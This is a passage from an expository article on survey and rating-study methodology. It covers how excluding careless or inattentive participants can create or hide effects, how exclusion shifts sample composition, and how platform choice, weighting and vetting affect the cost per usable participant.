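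Excluding people who failed the questionnaire checks removed most of these correlations, including every one that involved depression. A few of those that remained, such as links between anxiety and how people reacted to losses, matched earlier research. Removing the same number of people at random left most of the correlations in place, so the smaller sample was not the main reason for the change.

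Excluding people who did no better than chance at the game made little difference. Only 7% of participants played that badly, and many people who clicked through the questionnaires made some effort in the game, where they could earn a bonus. In the second study, with 393 people and a harder game, either kind of exclusion was enough. Zorowitz and colleagues recommend checking every part of a study separately. Of 49 similar studies by other researchers, 80% screened people's behaviour in the task but only 39% screened their questionnaire answers.

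Zorowitz and colleagues drew samples of different sizes from their data while keeping the share of careless people fixed. False correlations became more likely as the samples grew, except when very few people were careless. Random errors cancel out in a large sample, but careless people's scores all shift in the same direction, and a larger sample detects this shift more reliably.

Careless answers can create a false correlation between two measures that are otherwise unrelated. Suppose a share c of participants is careless, and the measures are uncorrelated within both the careful and careless groups. If careless participants score higher on one measure by an average of x and lower on the other by y, combining the groups creates a covariance of −c(1 − c)xy. If 10% of participants are careless and both differences equal one standard deviation, the correlation is about −0.08. It would be statistically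 significant in about 21% of studies with 200 participants and 74% of studies with 1,000, compared with 5% at either size without the careless participants.

*Careless Responding* argues that such inflated findings are common and that most psychologists underestimate the risk. Its reanalysis of data from three prominent articles found that many of the published effects would have been larger, some dramatically, if the original researchers had not screened strictly.

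This is consistent with the evidence that carelessness weakens effects in experiments. Random assignment puts about the same share of careless people in each group, so their unusual scores cancel out when the researcher compares the groups. Correlations between ratings and traits such as depression or heavy chatbot use lack this protection because people are not randomly assigned to have those traits. The risk is greatest when most careful people choose the same end of a scale, as they might when asked how offensive a harmless AI answer is.

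If depression makes people less attentive, strictly excluding inattentive people could hide a real link between depression and poor performance. Zorowitz and colleagues tested this with a small group of diagnosed patients and healthy volunteers. The patients failed a check in 10 of 45 sessions (22%) and the volunteers in 6 of 20 (30%). The result is reassuring, but the sample is far too small to rule out the problem, especially for conditions such as severe ADHD that directly affect attention.

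### Excluding people after they have seen different versions

Random assignment makes the groups in an experiment comparable at the start. Excluding people who fail a later check can undo this, because the version of the experiment they saw may affect whether they pass.

Suppose 1,000 people each rate either a short or a long AI answer, and length doesn't affect anyone's rating. Half the people in each group are patient and give the answer 6 out of 7, while the other half are impatient and give it 4. Everyone then answers a comprehension question about what they read. All the patient people pass. Among the impatient people, 90% pass after the short answer but only 40% after the long one.

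| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before exclusion | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Patient people who remain | 250 | 250 |
| Impatient people who remain | 225 | 100 |
| Average rating after exclusion | 5.05 | 5.43 |

Exclusion has created a difference of 0.38 points in favour of long answers, even though every rating was honest and the check worked as intended. The overall exclusion rate of 17.5% is unremarkable, but the gap between 5% in one group and 30% in the other should warn the researcher that something is wrong. Equal exclusion rates would not prove that the comparison is fair, since the two versions could drive away equal numbers of different kinds of people.

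Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) show in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that this bias can go in either direction and be of any size. They reviewed 75 articles on experiments, published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. In about a quarter of the articles, researchers had dropped participants because of something that happened after the experiment began. In others, they had made the related mistake of statistically controlling for such events.

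Mathur (2025), in *On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks*, gives two conditions under which simply excluding inattentive people is valid. First, the outcome must not affect attention, as it would if people who disliked an answer stopped reading because of it. Second, nothing can affect both attention and the outcome. Mathur considers the second condition strict and expects many studies to break it. Age could easily break it, since it can influence both how carefully people read and what they think of AI. In the example above, patience breaks it.

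Mathur proposes measuring such characteristics and controlling for them in the analysis. In the example, comparing people who are similarly patient would remove the false difference. This method works only for characteristics the researcher measured, and few rating studies measure patience. Nakamura and Imai add that it assumes the checks correctly identify who was attentive.

A safer approach is to check attention before people see different versions of an experiment. Kane and colleagues had everyone read the same passage of roughly 140 words and answer factual questions about it, then randomly assigned them to versions of the experiment. Since the experiment could not affect these answers, the researchers could analyse attentive people separately and still have comparable groups. Across five studies in 2019 and 2020, with participants from MTurk, Qualtrics, Lucid and a nationally representative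 panel, effects were stronger among people who had answered correctly. A rating study could use a practice item in the same way.

An early check cannot detect people who stop paying attention later, and it may also influence how people respond. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off formally. For example, a check that uses a passage about crime might change how people react to a later article about policing. Kane and colleagues used neutral passages, randomly omitted them for some participants, and found no sign that reading one changed the results. For most rating studies, the risk of influencing responses is probably smaller than the risk from excluding people afterwards.

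### Rules chosen after seeing the results

Researchers have a lot of freedom in choosing whom to exclude. In Webb and Tangney's survey, different defensible rules excluded between 12% and 91% of participants. A researcher who tries several rules and reports the one with the clearest result is more likely to report a false effect, even without meaning to mislead anyone.

If there is no real difference between two groups, one test has a 5% chance of a false positive. Suppose the researcher also tests only the 69% of people who pass a check, and reports whichever result is significant. If passing is unrelated to the ratings, the chance of a false positive rises to nearly 8%. The increase is modest because the two tests share most of their data. With several checks, different time limits and a choice of how many failures to allow, the researcher can have dozens of alternative tests, and the chance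 rises further.

Researchers can prevent this by publicly registering the rule before they collect data. The plan has to specify each check and its correct answer, the number of failures that leads to exclusion, and any time limit, to leave no room for choice. It should also cover dropouts. The plan for *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), an experiment on how TikTok shapes Americans' views of China, gives the wording of two pre-experiment attention checks. The researchers will exclude people who fail them and test whether dropout differs between groups. If it does, they will report reweighted results and estimate how much the missing people could have changed the finding.

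Reporting results with and without exclusions lets readers see whether the exclusion rule mattered. The preregistered plan for *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026), a study of how people judge political candidates, was to exclude anyone who failed one instructed item, and only 1.3% failed it. Excluding them changed the estimates by 0.003 on average and did not change which ones were statistically significant. So few exclusions could hardly have changed the results much. The comparison is more informative when a rule removes a fifth of the sample. Zorowitz and colleagues advise researchers to report how many people each check flagged and what cutoff they used.

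Registering a bad exclusion rule in advance does not make it valid. The comprehension question about the short and long answers would still have produced the same false difference.

If the results with and without careless participants disagree, which to trust more depends on the type of study. In a randomised experiment, the analysis that keeps everyone assigned to a group is safer for judging whether an effect exists, although it probably understates the effect's size. In a correlational study, the analysis that excludes careless participants is usually more credible, because a correlation that appears only when they are included may come entirely from their answers.

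## Who remains after exclusion

Exclusion changes the make-up of a sample whenever one group fails the checks more often than another. This often affects the results less than the change in make-up suggests. Sometimes exclusion improves the sample, because some of the people removed never belonged to the group they claimed to belong to.

### How uneven losses shift a result

Suppose 1,000 people complete a rating study, and 200 of them (20%) are under 30. The checks remove half of the younger people and a quarter of everyone else. That leaves 100 younger and 600 older people, so the younger group's share falls from 20% to 14%.

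The shift in the average result follows a simple rule:

shift = exclusion rate × (average among people kept − average among people excluded)

Suppose 40% of younger people and 60% of older people prefer the longer of two AI answers, and within each age group preference is unrelated to who fails. Overall, 56% prefer the longer answer, compared with 57.1% of the 700 people kept and 53.3% of the 300 excluded. Exclusion therefore raises the result by 1.1 points, which is the 30% exclusion rate multiplied by the 3.8-point gap between those kept and those excluded.

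A low exclusion rate limits how far exclusion can shift the result. If a vetted panel loses 5% of its participants and their preferences differ from those of the remaining participants by 20 points, the result shifts by one point. At an exclusion rate of 50%, the same gap would shift it by ten. Researchers can rarely calculate this gap because it depends on how the excluded people would have answered with care, which cannot be inferred from random clicks.

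Weighting can restore the groups' original shares. The researcher counts each remaining younger person as 1.4 people (20% divided by 14.3%) and each older person as 0.933 (80% divided by 85.7%), which brings the result back to 56%. Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, and the design effect is the factor by which they increase its variance. When the weights average 1, the design effect is the average of their squares, here (100 × 1.4² + 600 × 0.933²)/700, or about 1.03. The loss of precision is small, since the 700 weighted people give the same precision as 682 unweighted ones.

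Weighting works only if the younger people who remain resemble those who were excluded. Suppose 50% of the younger people who remain prefer the longer answer, but only 30% of those excluded do. The true figure is still 56%, but the unweighted sample gives 58.6%, and weighting lowers this only to 58%. Recruiting replacements until younger people again make up 20% of the sample relies on the same assumption, because the replacements also have to pass the checks.

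### Which groups fail more often

*Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?* (Berinsky, Margolis and Sances, 2014) is often cited on who fails attention checks. According to *Surviving the screens* (Blatte and Schaffner, 2026), that study found that young, Black, male and less educated respondents failed more often. *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths* (Rettig and Blom, 2024) describes the education difference in the 2014 study as barely visible, and cites studies that found no difference by age or gender. Almost all of this research used opt-in samples or special groups such as students.

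Rettig and Blom tested 4,026 members of the German Internet Panel, which recruits people by random sampling. In November 2018, the survey asked them whether Germany should leave the European Union, but the text above the question told them to click on the survey's logo instead of answering. The researchers randomly varied the length of this text from 58 to 347 words. Of those shown the shortest version, 79% clicked on the logo, compared with 41% of those shown the longest. Overall, 39% did not click on it.

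The table shows how removing everyone who failed would change the sample. The last column can be calculated from the other two and the overall pass rate.

| Group | Share of full sample | Share of people who passed | Approximate failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 29 | 13.3% | 11.8% | 46% |
| Aged 49 to 58 | 24.4% | 25.6% | 36% |
| Men | 51.8% | 48.4% | 43% |
| Women | 48.2% | 51.6% | 35% |
| Lowest education level | 15.5% | 13.2% | 48% |
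| Highest education level | 33.2% | 35.8% | 34% |
| Joined the panel in 2012 or 2014 | 56.1% | 52.0% | 44% |
| Joined the panel in 2018 | 43.9% | 48.0% | 34% |

Rettig and Blom conclude that removing inattentive people will probably bias the remaining sample. The differences between attentive and inattentive people are probably real, since people could not sign themselves up for this panel or get in with an invented identity. But the differences are modest, as a check that removed 39% of the sample changed none of these groups' shares by more than about four points. If men's and women's opinions on a question differed by 20 points, the change in the gender balance would shift the overall result by 0.7 points.

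The larger risk is that people who fail differ from people of the same age, gender and education who pass. Rettig and Blom point out that some panel members may have skipped the text because they had already made up their minds about the European Union. Excluding them would remove people with settled opinions, and demographic weighting would not correct for that loss.

Longer texts lowered the pass rate in every group, but Rettig and Blom found no evidence that they widened the differences between groups. Shorter instructions would therefore keep more people from every group in the sample.

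A sample can also look balanced after a poor exclusion rule is applied, if the rule's errors cancel out. Rettig and Blom tried a speed limit of 300 milliseconds per word, which would have removed 43% of the sample but barely changed the share of highly educated people, from 33.2% to 33.1%. The limit would have wrongly removed many fast readers who clicked on the logo as instructed, 44% of whom were highly educated. It would also have kept slower people who missed the instruction, and they were more often poorly educated.

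*Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources* (Braitman, 2022) reports more reassuring results from two studies of 407 and 528 American students. Failing a check had no significant link with most demographic characteristics, although failure rates varied across some racial identities. Braitman infers that filtering may not reduce a sample's diversity. But students differ little in age and education, two of the traits that mattered in Germany, so the result probably does not extend to the general public.

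Exclusion could shrink some groups without researchers noticing. People with dyslexia or ADHD, for example, may have more trouble with an instruction buried in a long paragraph or with a tight time limit. Few rating studies ask about either condition, so the demographic table would not show the loss, and researchers could not correct for it by weighting.

### Representative samples and careful samples

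*Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (Stagnaro et al., 2026) compared 13,053 people from nine sources. Samples with demographic quotas were more representative, including in their attitudes and responses to experiments, but their answers were often less valid, a measure that covers attention, effort, honesty, speeding and dropout.

Mobile devices may partly explain the careless answers. An online summary of the study reports that about 70% of participants on Lucid and Forthright, the two most representative sources, used mobile devices, compared with less than 10% elsewhere. But in the German panel, smartphone users passed the check more often than people on computers or tablets, so phones do not necessarily make people careless. The sources also recruit people differently, which could explain both the phone use and the careless answers.

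Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) cite research by Arechar and Rand, who found that an influx of new workers to Mechanical Turk in March 2020, early in the pandemic, made samples less attentive but more representative of the United States. Experienced survey takers may answer more carefully, but they are less typical of the general population.

Stagnaro and colleagues found that excluding careless people with two attention checks early in the study improved validity without making the samples less representative. According to the summary, average validity rose from 0.771 to 0.822, with the largest gains in the worst samples. Lucid's sample became less representative when the researchers required people to pass more than two checks.

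This fits the German result if strictness makes the difference. Two easy questions at the start mostly catch people who are not reading at all. An instruction near the end of a four-paragraph text also catches many people who read most surveys well enough, and those people are more likely to come from particular groups.

### Pew's test of three exclusion rules

Applying several exclusion rules to the same people shows most clearly who each rule removes. Mercer (2026) made this comparison for the Pew Research Center in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, using a survey of 11,114 American adults. CloudResearch supplied the sample from Cint's Lucid exchange, without demographic quotas. The survey ran from 14 to 19 November 2024, shortly after the presidential election.

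One rule excluded anyone who said yes to any of four trap questions, to which almost everyone's true answer is no. The questions asked whether people used Fizzypress, an invented social network; had received money in 2023 from a railway agency abolished in 1920; had visited the International Space Station; or had served on a Polar-class icebreaker. Between 6% and 10% said yes to each question, and the rule removed 1,963 people (18%) in total.

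Another rule used Sentry, CloudResearch's automated prescreening, which combines a few short questions with device and location checks. Sentry normally turns people away before a survey starts, but here it let everyone through so that Mercer could see the answers of those it would have rejected. It flagged 5,369 people (48%). Of these, 70% had given a problematic written answer, 47% had shown a tendency to agree with everything, and only 7% had failed a fraud check.

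The remaining rule kept only people whom Mercer's team could find in a commercial database of American voters. Just under half of the sample agreed to give a name and address, and the team matched 73% of these people. The rule removed 7,137 people (64%), including everyone who had declined.

Mercer judged each rule by three signs of poor data in the answers that remained. The first was answering yes to at least ten of 15 yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics. The second was a written answer that made no sense or looked AI-generated. The third was the order effect, which is the percentage-point increase in how often people choose an option when it appears first. It should be close to zero among careful people. Mercer weighted each version of the sample to the same census figures.

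| | Everyone kept | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Problematic written answers | 12% | 7% | 5% | Almost unchanged |
| Average order effect, all adults | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Average order effect, ages 18 to 29 | 11 points | 4 points | 6 points | 15 points |
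| Average order effect, Hispanic adults | 12 points | 5 points | 6 points | 16 points |
| Harris's lead over Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

Trap questions and prescreening both helped, but prescreening removed nearly three times as many people for a similar improvement. Prescreening did better on written answers partly because Sentry includes a written question. Trap questions are similarly suited to finding people who say yes to everything. The order effect is a fairer test, and prescreening did slightly worse on it than trap questions, so many of the additional people it removed were probably answering properly.

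Keeping only people who matched voter records made the data worse. Of those who declined to give their details, 3% said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. On a question about undocumented immigrants, the order effect was two points among people who declined and nine in the full sample. The rule had removed mostly careful people who valued their privacy, while some insincere people had supplied details that matched a real voter, who may have been someone else.

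All three rules made the estimate of the presidential vote less accurate. Trump won by about two points, but the candidates were tied in the full sample, and Harris led under every rule. Mercer attributes this to insincere people tending to claim they had voted for the winner. People with problematic written answers favoured Trump by 29 points, whichever candidate appeared first. In an earlier Pew study about the 2020 election, people who said yes to almost everything favoured Biden, the winner, by 34 to 51 points.

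The full sample contained too many sincere Harris voters and too many insincere people claiming to have voted for Trump, and these errors largely cancelled out. Removing the insincere answers left the excess of Harris voters with nothing to offset it. A researcher who judged the exclusion rules only by how closely the sample matched the election result would have concluded that excluding nobody was best.

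### When a shrinking group is a correction

Trap questions flagged Hispanic participants 22 points more often than non-Hispanic White participants, and prescreening flagged them 19 points more often. Both rules were also especially likely to flag people who said they were under 30. Mercer argues that insincere people often claim to belong to these groups, perhaps because researchers want them and the claim gets a person into more surveys. The gaps may therefore reflect false claims rather than discrimination against young and Hispanic people. The yes/no format that surveys often use to ask about Hispanic ethnicity may also contribute, since insincere people tend to say yes.

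Suppose 900 sincere people take a survey and 10% of them, or 90, are Hispanic. Another 100 people click without reading, and half of them answer yes when asked if they are Hispanic. The sample then appears to include 140 Hispanic participants, or 14%, but 50 of those answers are false. An exclusion rule that removed only the 100 careless respondents would remove 36% of the apparent Hispanic participants and 6% of everyone else. The Hispanic share would fall from 14% to 10%, which would look like bias even though all the sincere participants remained.

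People who wrongly report belonging to a group distort its results most when the group is very small. Blatte and Schaffner studied the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey run by the polling company YouGov. YouGov had already removed people who answered too quickly or gave nonsensical answers. Blatte and Schaffner looked for people who supported two opposite policies, such as always allowing abortion and banning it entirely. In 2022, 839 of 60,000 participants identified as transgender, and 240 of them (29%) contradicted themselves at least once, about three times the rate in the full sample. Removing those 240 widened Biden's lead among transgender voters from 59 to 69 points. Among Hispanic voters, a much larger group, removing everyone who contradicted themselves changed Trump's share by less than two points.

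To tell whether exclusions corrected a sample or removed genuine participants, a researcher needs evidence from outside the exclusion rule. A random sample is the best source, because people cannot volunteer for it under a false identity. In Pew's 2023 comparison, 19% of Hispanic participants and 15% of under-30s in opt-in samples said yes to at least ten of 16 questions, compared with 1% to 2% in panels recruited by random sampling. If young and Hispanic people were generally careless, the random samples should have shown it too. The research company SSRS, in *How Machine Learning and a Parallel Probability Sample Can Help*, proposes running a random sample alongside an opt-in survey to detect bad data.

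Most rating studies cannot afford a random sample, but they can compare the people in a group who fail checks with those who pass. Among transgender voters in the Cooperative Election Study, 18% of those who never contradicted themselves reported voting for Trump, compared with 34% of those who contradicted themselves once and 45% of those who did so twice. Such a steep rise suggests that many of the people who contradicted themselves did not belong to the group. It does not prove this of any individual, and Blatte and Schaffner do not assume it is true of all of them.

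Information collected before the study can also help detect false claims. People who told a panel their age two years ago were not trying to qualify for a particular survey. If someone now gives an age that differs by 20 years, that is good evidence of a false claim, but a different answer about chatbot use is not, because their use may have really changed. Asking for the same fact in two forms, such as age and year of birth, can also reveal inconsistencies, although a practised liar can give consistent answers.

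Researchers could also ask half of the participants a yes-or-no question about whether they are Hispanic and have the other half choose their background from a list. Careless people should end up in the Hispanic group less often with the list. If the group's failure rate is also lower with the list, that would point to false claims. If the rate is the same, the exclusion rule is more likely to be removing real members.

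When none of this evidence is available, the source of the sample is a rough guide. On an open exchange with a yes/no screening question, a fall in a rare group's share is probably at least partly a correction. On a panel that verifies identity, with a check hidden in a long text, a fall is more likely to be a real loss. Both can happen in the same sample.

The distinction affects how to weight the data. In the example with 140 apparent Hispanic participants, weighting the group back to its original 14% after exclusion would give the 90 real ones too much influence. The target share should come from an outside source such as the census. Weighting without excluding anyone can also give careless people too much influence, because they often claim to belong to groups that are scarce in the sample. In the 2020 Cooperative Election Study, people who contradicted themselves on both pairs of policies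 received an average weight of 1.38, compared with 0.98 for those who never did.

### Bias from who joins the platform

Even perfect checks can only filter the people who signed up. In November and December 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis gave the same survey to 1,510 Americans on Prolific and 1,099 from panels run by Ipsos and other companies (*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, 2026). They used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity.

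The quotas worked for age and sex and came fairly close for ethnicity, although Hispanic people made up only 8% of the Prolific sample, compared with 19% of the population. The samples differed much more on characteristics without quotas. On Prolific, 64% had held a conversation with an AI system or robot, compared with 29% in the Ipsos sample, and 36% had no religion, compared with 22%. Prolific participants were also more liberal and better educated.

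After weighting, the Prolific and Ipsos samples still differed significantly on 82% of the survey's questions. Prolific participants showed less moral concern for AI and saw it as less of a threat. 57% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the Ipsos sample. Exclusions on a vetted panel could hardly produce a nine-point difference. If checks removed 10% of participants, the people removed would have to differ from the rest by 90 points.

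Measured traits explained little of the difference between the Prolific and Ipsos samples. Pauketat and colleagues estimated how much of the gap on each of six attitude measures could be explained by traits such as age, income, politics and experience with AI. For moral concern, these traits explained 4% of the gap. On four of the six measures, they predicted higher scores on Prolific, but the actual scores were lower. Weighting Prolific's participants to match the Ipsos sample on these traits would have widened those four gaps.

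The comparison shows that the choice of source matters, but not that the Ipsos figures are correct. The Ipsos sample also came from online panels and relied on quotas. Its participants scored higher on all six measures, so they both cared more about AI and felt more threatened by it. Some of them may have agreed with any statement they were shown. That cannot fully explain the higher scores, because the Prolific participants more often said yes to questions about their experiences with AI.

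A quota sample can match the census closely and still misrepresent the population's opinions. In a 2016 comparison of ten samples, the Pew Research Center found that a sample's demographic match before weighting was a poor predictor of its accuracy. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes advice from the American Association for Public Opinion Research against calling volunteer panels representative. Naming a rating study's platform, quotas and exclusion rule is more informative than calling its sample representative.

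### What weighting can and cannot recover

Weighting reliably corrects the share of each group whose size the researcher knows, but whether it also corrects the result depends on who is missing within each group. Mercer's four versions of the Pew sample all used weights based on the same census figures, yet the average order effect ranged from three to nine points and Harris's lead from zero to seven.

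Precision is usually a smaller problem than representativeness. The design effect was 1.19 for the Prolific sample and 1.07 for the Ipsos sample, so weighting reduced Prolific's 1,510 people to an effective sample size of 1,269. That is still a good-sized sample, but it gave different answers from the Ipsos sample. Adding more people from the same platform would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the views of people who never join.

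Weighting also cannot make up for missing people in results for a single group. In the example at the start, 100 of the 200 younger people remained. Counting each of them as 1.4 people corrects the overall average, but any result for younger people alone still comes from 100 answers. Its margin of error is about ten percentage points, compared with seven before exclusion.

An unrepresentative sample matters less for experiments than for opinion estimates. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) repeated 27 survey experiments, first run on nationally representative samples, with online convenience samples. The convenience samples had a clearly different make-up but produced very similar effects. Coppock and colleagues think this is because the effects vary little from person to person. For example, if citing sources raises everyone's rating of an AI answer by half a point, researchers will measure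 about the same effect whoever takes part.

*Generalizing toward Nonrespondents* also states that an unrepresentative sample can give a biased estimate of a treatment's effect when the treatment affects some people more than others. It compares people who were eager to take surveys with people who were reluctant, and finds broadly similar effects in both groups. This is encouraging, but the comparison includes only people who eventually took part.

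Differences between groups are much harder to recover than average effects. Stagnaro and colleagues included an experiment in which Americans judge government spending on "welfare" more harshly than spending on "the poor". According to the summary of their study, the average effect appeared in all nine samples, and weighting recovered average effects even on unfiltered Mechanical Turk. But the size of the effect differed by party, race and age only in the more representative samples, and weighting the other samples did not recover those differences. A researcher who wants to know whether older and younger people respond differently to the same AI answer therefore needs to recruit enough careful participants from both age groups at the start.

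## What a usable rating costs and what vetting in advance changes

Researchers pay for many of the ratings they discard, so a usable rating costs more than the listed fee. Vetting people before the main study can reduce this waste, but the published exclusion rate then omits those who fail the vetting, and workers bear some of the cost.

### The cost of one usable participant

Suppose each participant earns w, and the platform adds a fee of φ times that amount. Of everyone who completes the study, the researcher rejects a share r without pay and pays another share x whose data are later excluded. The researcher therefore pays for a share 1 − r and keeps a share 1 − r − x. If the platform charges nothing for rejected submissions,

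cost per usable participant = w(1 + φ)(1 − r)/(1 − r − x)

If a study pays participants $4 each, the platform adds a fee of one third, 5% of participants are rejected without pay and 35% are paid but excluded, each usable participant costs $8.44. Without any losses, the cost would be $5.33. Prolific charges universities and non-profits a fee of one third, according to its page *What is your pricing?*. Companies pay about 43%, which would raise the $8.44 to $9.05.

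The exclusion rate in this example is 40%. Each usable participant would have cost $8.89 if the researcher had paid everyone who was excluded, and $5.33 if the researcher had rejected them all. Researchers who reject more of the people they exclude therefore save money even when their final data are the same.

The same calculation works for single ratings. The researcher in the opening example paid for 720 submissions and kept 11,400 ratings. If the twelve-minute task paid $3, the submissions cost $2,880 including Prolific's academic fee, and the minimum payments to the 150 people screened out added about $28. Each usable rating then cost 25.5 cents, compared with 20 cents if the researcher had kept every rating.

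### When the cheap source costs more

If one source charges half as much per participant as another, it is cheaper per usable participant only if the researcher can keep more than half as large a share of its participants. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) tested this in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, with no funding from any platform. They gave the same survey, which they expected to take eight minutes, to Americans from five sources. Participants from MTurk, CloudResearch's approved list of MTurk workers and Prolific earned $0.96 each. Qualtrics set its own rewards, and psychology students took part for course credit.

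Participants counted as high quality only if they failed no more than one of five attention checks, took at least three minutes, and left no nonsensical comments. They also could not share a worker ID, IP address or location with anyone else, and they had to say that their own data were good enough to use.

| Source | People | Total cost | Cost per person | High quality | Cost per high-quality person |
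|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 496 | $640 | $1.29 | 68% | $1.90 |
| CloudResearch approved list | 505 | $625 | $1.24 | 62% | $2.00 |
| MTurk | 500 | $575 | $1.15 | 26% | $4.36 |
| Qualtrics | 575 | $2,500 | $4.35 | 53% | $8.17 |
| Students | 555 | $0 | $0 | 53% | $0 |

MTurk was the cheapest paid source per participant, but it cost more than twice as much as Prolific per high-quality participant. At MTurk's lower price, 61% of its workers would have had to meet the quality standard to match Prolific's cost per high-quality participant.

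The size of the gap depends on that standard, which is strict. Only 53% of MTurk workers had a unique location, and only 54% vouched for their own data. On Prolific, 14% did not vouch for theirs, though some of them may have been honestly reporting a brief lapse. If the only requirement had been to recall a colour named in the consent form, each usable participant would have cost $1.52 on MTurk and $1.31 on Prolific.

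The prices are also out of date. Prolific now requires at least $8 an hour and recommends $12, based on participants' actual median completion time. Prolific participants took a median of over ten minutes on the survey, so their $0.96 came to roughly $5.50 an hour. If the same share met the standard, the survey would now cost $2.73 per high-quality participant at Prolific's minimum pay and academic fee, or $4.09 at the recommended pay. MTurk has closed, but its last price list, Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing*, adds a second 20% fee to tasks with ten or more assignments. With that fee, posting the survey as one large task would have raised the cost on MTurk from $4.36 to $5.09.

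Gupta and colleagues spent about the same amount on each source of participants, including payments to people who failed the quiz on the instructions. Each person in the analysis cost $3.01 on MTurk, $4.36 on Prolific and $22.08 in the university laboratory, not counting the laboratory itself. Dividing each budget by the effective sample size instead gives about $19 on MTurk, $7 on Prolific and $30 in the laboratory, so MTurk loses most of its price advantage over the laboratory.

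Gordon and colleagues report in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* that panels with their own participants charged more per person than marketplaces but were the cheapest option once the researchers required a minimum quality. Using a 90% quality threshold, Bradley (2026) puts the cost per good respondent at $8.26 on these panels and $74.43 on marketplaces in *The AI agent debate in online research*. Bradley is the chief executive of Prolific, which funded the study. If a marketplace respondent cost $3, for example, $74.43 would mean that only 4% met the threshold. A lower threshold would make the gap much smaller.

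Bradley also writes that the cheapest platforms per respondent were always the most expensive once the threshold applied. That pattern does not hold in the comparison by Douglas and colleagues, where Qualtrics cost the most by either measure.

### How a small group can take most of the budget

Suppose a researcher wants 500 usable participants, including 100 from a group that 3% of people on the platform say they belong to. The platform's profiles do not record this trait, so the researcher asks about it at the start of the study and pays $0.14 plus the fee to each person screened out. The main study pays $4. The checks exclude 5% of other participants but 60% of those who say they belong to the group, perhaps because many of them do not.

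| | Everyone else | Quota group |
|---|---|---|
| Usable participants wanted | 400 | 100 |
| Excluded after payment | 5% | 60% |
| Paid submissions needed | 421 | 250 |
| Cost of these submissions | $2,245 | $1,333 |
| People screened out | 0 | 8,083 |
| Cost of screening them out | $0 | $1,509 |
| Total cost | $2,245 | $2,842 |
| Cost per usable participant | $5.61 | $28.42 |

The quota group makes up 20% of the final sample but takes 56% of the budget. If its exclusion rate were also 5%, it would take 35% of the budget. Exclusions are expensive in this group because the researcher has to screen out about 32 more people to find each replacement.

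Some platforms charge extra for finding rare groups. CloudResearch charged a basic fee of 20% of pay for using its MTurk software, plus a fee that depended on how hard the group was to find, so older adults cost more than younger ones.

A researcher who is running out of money can fill a quota more cheaply by relaxing the exclusion rule for the quota group alone. But if most of the failures come from people who falsely claimed to belong to the group, most of the raters this adds will not belong to it.

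### Staff time and replacement rounds

Someone also has to check the submissions. If each check takes one minute and staff cost $30 an hour, the researcher spends 50 cents on every submission, including those that are excluded. With a 40% exclusion rate, this adds 83 cents to the cost of each usable participant, raising it from $8.44 to $9.28.

Rejections usually take longer because the researcher must document the reason and may have to deal with a complaint. Rejecting a $4 submission saves $5.33, but ten minutes of staff time costs $5. For short studies, paying a doubtful participant can be as cheap as rejecting them.

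Replacing excluded people also causes delays. If a researcher needs 600 usable participants and excludes 40% of each round, the first 600 recruits yield 360. The next 240 yield 144, and after five rounds the study is still six people short. If each round takes two days to check, five rounds take ten days. Recruiting 1,000 people at the start costs the same in payments and needs only one round, but it requires a good estimate of the exclusion rate, which is a strong reason to run a pilot.

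Unpaid participants can take longer to recruit. The student sample in the five-source comparison took a 14-week semester to collect, while each of the paid samples took days. Cuskley and Sulik argue that careful online research on MTurk is not necessarily cheaper than research in person, because designing a good online study takes considerable labour and expertise. They add that more of the work in online research comes before anyone takes part.

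### Recruiting in two stages

Celebi and colleagues recommend a two-stage method in a paper now titled *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*. Researchers recruit broadly for a short, cheap baseline study, then limit the main study to people whose baseline answers were high-quality. This lets them identify careless participants before paying for the longer, more expensive main study.

Suppose the baseline study takes three minutes and costs $0.80 per person including the fee, while the main study costs $5.33 per person. Of 1,000 people in the baseline study, 600 pass, and 80% of those (480) return for the main study. If they all answer carefully, the two studies together cost $3,360 ($800 + $2,560), or $7.00 per usable participant. Running the main study alone, paying everyone and excluding 40%, would cost $8.89 per usable participant.

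Two stages are cheaper than one only when the exclusion rate is higher than b/(am), where b is the baseline study's cost per person, m is the main study's cost per person, and a is the share of people passing the baseline who return for the main study. In this example the threshold is 19%. On a vetted panel where only 5% of people fail, two stages would cost $6.39 per usable participant and a single stage $5.61. The threshold falls as the main study gets longer and costs more. If the main study paid $16 instead of $4, the threshold would be just under 5%.

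Real savings will be somewhat smaller because people who pass a three-minute baseline study can still lose concentration later. The main study therefore still needs a few checks, and some returning participants will fail them.

In an experiment, the two-stage method avoids the bias that comes from excluding people after they have seen different versions. Researchers can also compare everyone's baseline answers to see how those who passed and returned differ from those who did not.

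Celebi and colleagues' comparison of platforms included a laboratory benchmark. Even supervised people make mistakes, so without such a benchmark a researcher could set a standard for the baseline study that many careful people would fail.

### Approved lists

A platform or vetting company can do the first stage for many researchers at once. CloudResearch did this for MTurk by assessing about 165,000 workers, approving about 100,000 and blocking the other 65,000. It combined three sources of evidence:

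- Researchers' private exclusion lists, which kept a worker out of one researcher's future studies without rejecting any past work. CloudResearch looked for workers whom several researchers had listed.
- Its own short surveys, which drew on a large collection of questions so that workers would not see the same ones again.
- Technical signs, such as foreign locations, repeated use of one device, and software that fills in grids of questions automatically.

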